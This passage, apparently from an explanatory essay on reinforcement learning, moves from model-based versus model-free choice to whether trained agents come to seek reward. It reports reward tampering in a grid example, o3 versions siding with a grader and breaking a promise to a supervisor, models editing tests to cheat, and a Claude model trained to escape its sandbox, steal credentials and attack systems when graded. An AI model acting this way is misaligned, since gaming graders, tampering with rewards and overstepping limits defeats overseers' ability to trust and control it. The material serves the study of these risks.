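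The two-room agent could learn the same trick. If A's reward often changed between 10 and 0, a Q-learner that remembered A's last reward could learn to go left after a 10 and right after a 0. It would then switch as fast as a planner. But the agent needs to have met the same change many times, and the trick would fail if B's reward suddenly became 50. The rats in the devaluation experiments had not practised for the change in their food, so a habit of this kind explains their behaviour poorly.

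Statistical tests can partly distinguish these strategies. The four-rule agent reacts only to the last trial, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials. The agent with the running estimate is harder to detect, but in simulations, a model of each strategy explained that strategy's choices better than models of the others did.

Akam and colleagues found another weakness in the original task, which is that planning doesn't increase the win rate. Their planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reported no benefit from planning in simulations. In a version with more reliable transitions and larger differences in reward, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the model-free agent 59.4%. But those changes also made the model-free agent look model-based in the standard analysis, unless the researchers corrected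 for how often it was already making the right choice.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a later design that occasionally reverses which symbol usually leads to which screen. After a reversal, "win on green, choose symbol 1" is the wrong rule, so fixed habits stop working, but a planner can carry on by updating its transition function.

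Conversely, a person who is planning can be mistaken for a model-free learner. Someone who plans by choosing between whole sequences of actions, such as "symbol 1, then the left option", may repeat a successful sequence regardless of the transition. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines this possibility.

### Do people store visits?

Devaluation and the standard two-step task are also limited because an agent with a successor representation passes both. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares changes in rewards with changes in transitions, using a design much like the vault and the closet.

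In their first experiment, 58 people each played twenty games. They learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward, and said which starting image they preferred. They then saw the sequences again from the second image onwards. In some games the final rewards had swapped, in others the second images now led to each other's endings, and in the rest nothing had changed. Finally, they rated the starting images again, without having seen what now followed them.

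People changed their preferences more after a reward swap than after a transition swap (p < 0.01). They still changed them far more after a transition swap than when nothing had changed, and they took longer to answer. In a second experiment, people chose their own route through the rooms of a castle, and they again adapted better to new rewards than to new transitions.

A planner should adapt equally well to new rewards and new transitions, as should a weighted mixture of planning and model-free learning like the one Daw and colleagues fitted. A simple model-free learner should adapt to neither. The successor representation predicts that people adapt better to new rewards, but people using it alone could not adapt to new transitions. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine stored predictions of future visits with something else. This could be some planning at decision time,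 which would explain the slower responses, or replay of past experience to update those predictions, as Dyna does with its values.

These results make it hard to maintain a strict division between model-based and model-free choice. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows that model-free updates can produce choices that look model-based when they operate on a successor representation. Likewise, an artificial agent that adapts at once to a new reward may be planning, using stored predictions of which states it will visit, or following a well-practised rule. Testing it with a reward unlike any in its training would reveal whether it relies on the rule, and changing the transitions several steps ahead would reveal whether it relies on the stored predictions.

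## Does the agent come to represent reward as something to pursue?

In the two-room building, the reward of 10 for entering room A can play three different roles:

- An update signal. The training program uses the number to adjust the agent's parameters.
- A prediction. Some part of the agent estimates how much reward will follow.
- A goal. The agent picks an action because it expects the action to bring reward.

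A model-free policy needs only the update signal. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, lets the agent act, measures the return G, and changes the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction to change the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. G only scales the step. If the agent goes left and receives 10, the step towards "left" is two and a half times as large as after a reward of 4. The policy never receives G as an input, and once training ends it runs without any rewards.

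A Q-learner also predicts reward, since its value of 8.8 for "left" estimates how much reward it will get. A planner such as MuZero rates imagined futures with a reward predictor, so reward is a goal that its designers built in.

### What does a planner's reward predictor measure?

Rewards usually come from a program, and a capable agent might be able to change that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when an agent would have a reason to do so. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function at first wrongly favours rocks. The agent can step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. If it walks past the user, the user corrects the function to +1 per diamond and −1 per rock.

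Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the faulty function gives +1 per rock and −1 per diamond based only on the final layout.

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score under its current function | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Switch the diamond reward to +1, then collect everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Walk past the user, then collect the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

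An agent that predicts the reward it will receive chooses to tamper, because tampering has the highest number in its column, 3. An agent that scores every future with its current reward function collects the rocks, because it doesn't use the altered function to score and so gains nothing by tampering.

That agent still has a reason to avoid the user, because it foresees that after a correction it would fetch the diamond, which its current function scores at −1. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if it will always use its current function. This variant expects to score 2 whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to take a detour. It walks past the user, who corrects the function, and it then collects the diamond.

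These results depend on the function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, for instance, the agent might want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Scoring futures with the current function also doesn't stop the agent from fooling that function. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and a function that counts the diamonds in view will reward it for doing so. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that knows the pictures are fake doesn't believe it has collected any diamonds. But the function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard if they are activations in a neural network.

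If the reward predictor is learned, the designers may not know which kind of agent they have built. MuZero and Dreamer train theirs on the rewards they receive. If the agent has never tampered with the program, "diamonds in the goal area" and "the number the program puts out" match on every training example, so the data doesn't determine which of them the predictor measures. They differ only in futures where the agent has altered the program. If the agent tampers once by accident, it creates an example where they differ, and further training pushes the predictor towards the number.

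### Turner's argument about model-free training

A policy trained with REINFORCE has no built-in reward predictor. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that such training will not usually produce an agent that seeks reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. One of his examples is getting the reward that normally comes from eating pizza without eating any. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

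He argues that the update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these need not have anything to do with reward. If a policy goes left because it recognises the left-hand door, a reward of 10 strengthens the connection between that door and going left. Suppose the building also has a switch that makes the program give a reward of 100 for every trip. A policy that never presses the switch never gets an update towards pressing it, however much reward it would bring.

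Turner later added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. PPO is more elaborate than REINFORCE, and developers often use it to train language models.

### Replies to Turner

The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A Q-learner that keeps trying every action, as its convergence guarantee requires, would eventually press the switch, and its Q-values would then favour pressing it again. A planner with an accurate model of the switch could choose to press it without ever having done so before. Other critics expect capable AI systems to plan at least some of the time, especially when a decision is important, as people do. If they are right, Turner's claim could be true of policy gradients and still have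 little bearing on the systems that matter most.

Part of the dispute is about words, because "the agent optimises reward" can be true of the training algorithm and false of the policy it finds. The algorithm searches for parameters that bring more reward, but the policy might simply respond to things it observes, such as doors, without representing reward.

A more serious reply is that training may strengthen computations about reward that are already there. A language model's pretraining data usually includes a good deal of text about how developers train and grade AI systems. If the model sometimes reasons during reinforcement learning that the tests probably check only a few cases, and scores higher when it does, the update strengthens that reasoning along with everything else that led to the answer. An agent with an implicit model of how its training works could therefore learn to seek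 reward, even though the method is model-free. The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone, so leaving a planner out of the design doesn't rule this out.

I think this reply is compatible with Turner's account of the update.

 It disputes only his expectation about which computations the update will find to strengthen, and that is an empirical matter.

### When training would favour reward-seeking

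Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 90% of the time and the others succeed 50% of the time, so the overall success rate is 54%. If an update scales the probability of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the share of attempts that reason about the grader rises to 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.54, or about 17%.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes of this kind follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

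change in a trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Here the covariance is 0.036, and dividing by 0.54 gives the same rise of about 7 percentage points. The trait only has to correlate with reward, so if a model's better answers also happen to be more boastful, boasting can spread even if it does nothing to raise the reward. The equation's estimates closely tracked the traits of language models during training with GRPO, a method that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task.

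Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers verified it on several models and training pipelines.

An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety can make it dominate even when it starts out very rare. To see why, suppose a task-specific habit starts with a weight of 1 and reward-seeking with a weight of 0.001, and each successful round of practice multiplies by 1.1 the weight of whatever contributed to it. After 100 rounds on one task, both have grown by the same factor, so reward-seeking still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. If the 100 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten tasks that each need a different habit, each habit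 grows for only 10 rounds and reaches about 2.6, while reward-seeking grows for all 100 and reaches about 13.8.

But variety helps any general strategy, including "do what the user wants." Reward-seeking has an advantage over that strategy only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motivations are about as plausible as wanting reward itself, and that they carry different risks.

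### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

A model that acts to please its grader and a model that acts to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish the two by changing a model's beliefs. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If the first copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader in 80% of its programs, and the second copy uses that same style in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would produce a negative gap.

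The documents describe only preferences, never a model acting on them, so the copies can't simply be imitating what they read. Both preferences are necessary because models taught only one party's preference in earlier trials inferred that the other parties shared it.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

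In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then needed the tool to finish its task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had opposite preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
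| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader on three of four tests. Such a bias could distort a single measurement, though it is less likely to explain a change between versions of the same model.

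They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. This kind of reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests out of habit. But on one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for a cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

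The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that this ambiguity would make a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

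### A model that seeks reward only when it sees a grader

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to produce the problem deliberately. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, like the agent in the grid that predicts the reward it will receive. The model never made unauthorised attacks before this training.

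The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would score well. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* says it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it pursued reward beyond the current episode, so its goal, if it had one, seems to have been a high score on the current task.

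### What the behaviour reveals about the network

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking partly by the model's internals: the model must represent its grader, and its beliefs about the grader must guide its behaviour. Their main experiments measure only the behaviour. The gaps show that the late version of o3 held information about the grader's preferences, kept it separate from the leadership's preferences, and acted on it, but they don't show how. The network might predict the score of each option and choose the highest, or it might have learned a rule such as "use whatever style scores well" and apply it without predicting any score. The gaps also don't show whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

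The models' written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence. In it, the models sometimes state that they aim to satisfy the grader. But on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Højmark and colleagues summarise more direct evidence from activations, which Anthropic reported for its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could separate environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones, and the separation grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the network behaved differently and earned less reward.

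That intervention shows that the network uses the representation to earn reward, which a probe alone could not show. But the intervention doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the representation, since the network could have learned from text what a grader is. A network can also use information about its grader to work out what a task requires, without preferring the grader's approval to completing the task.
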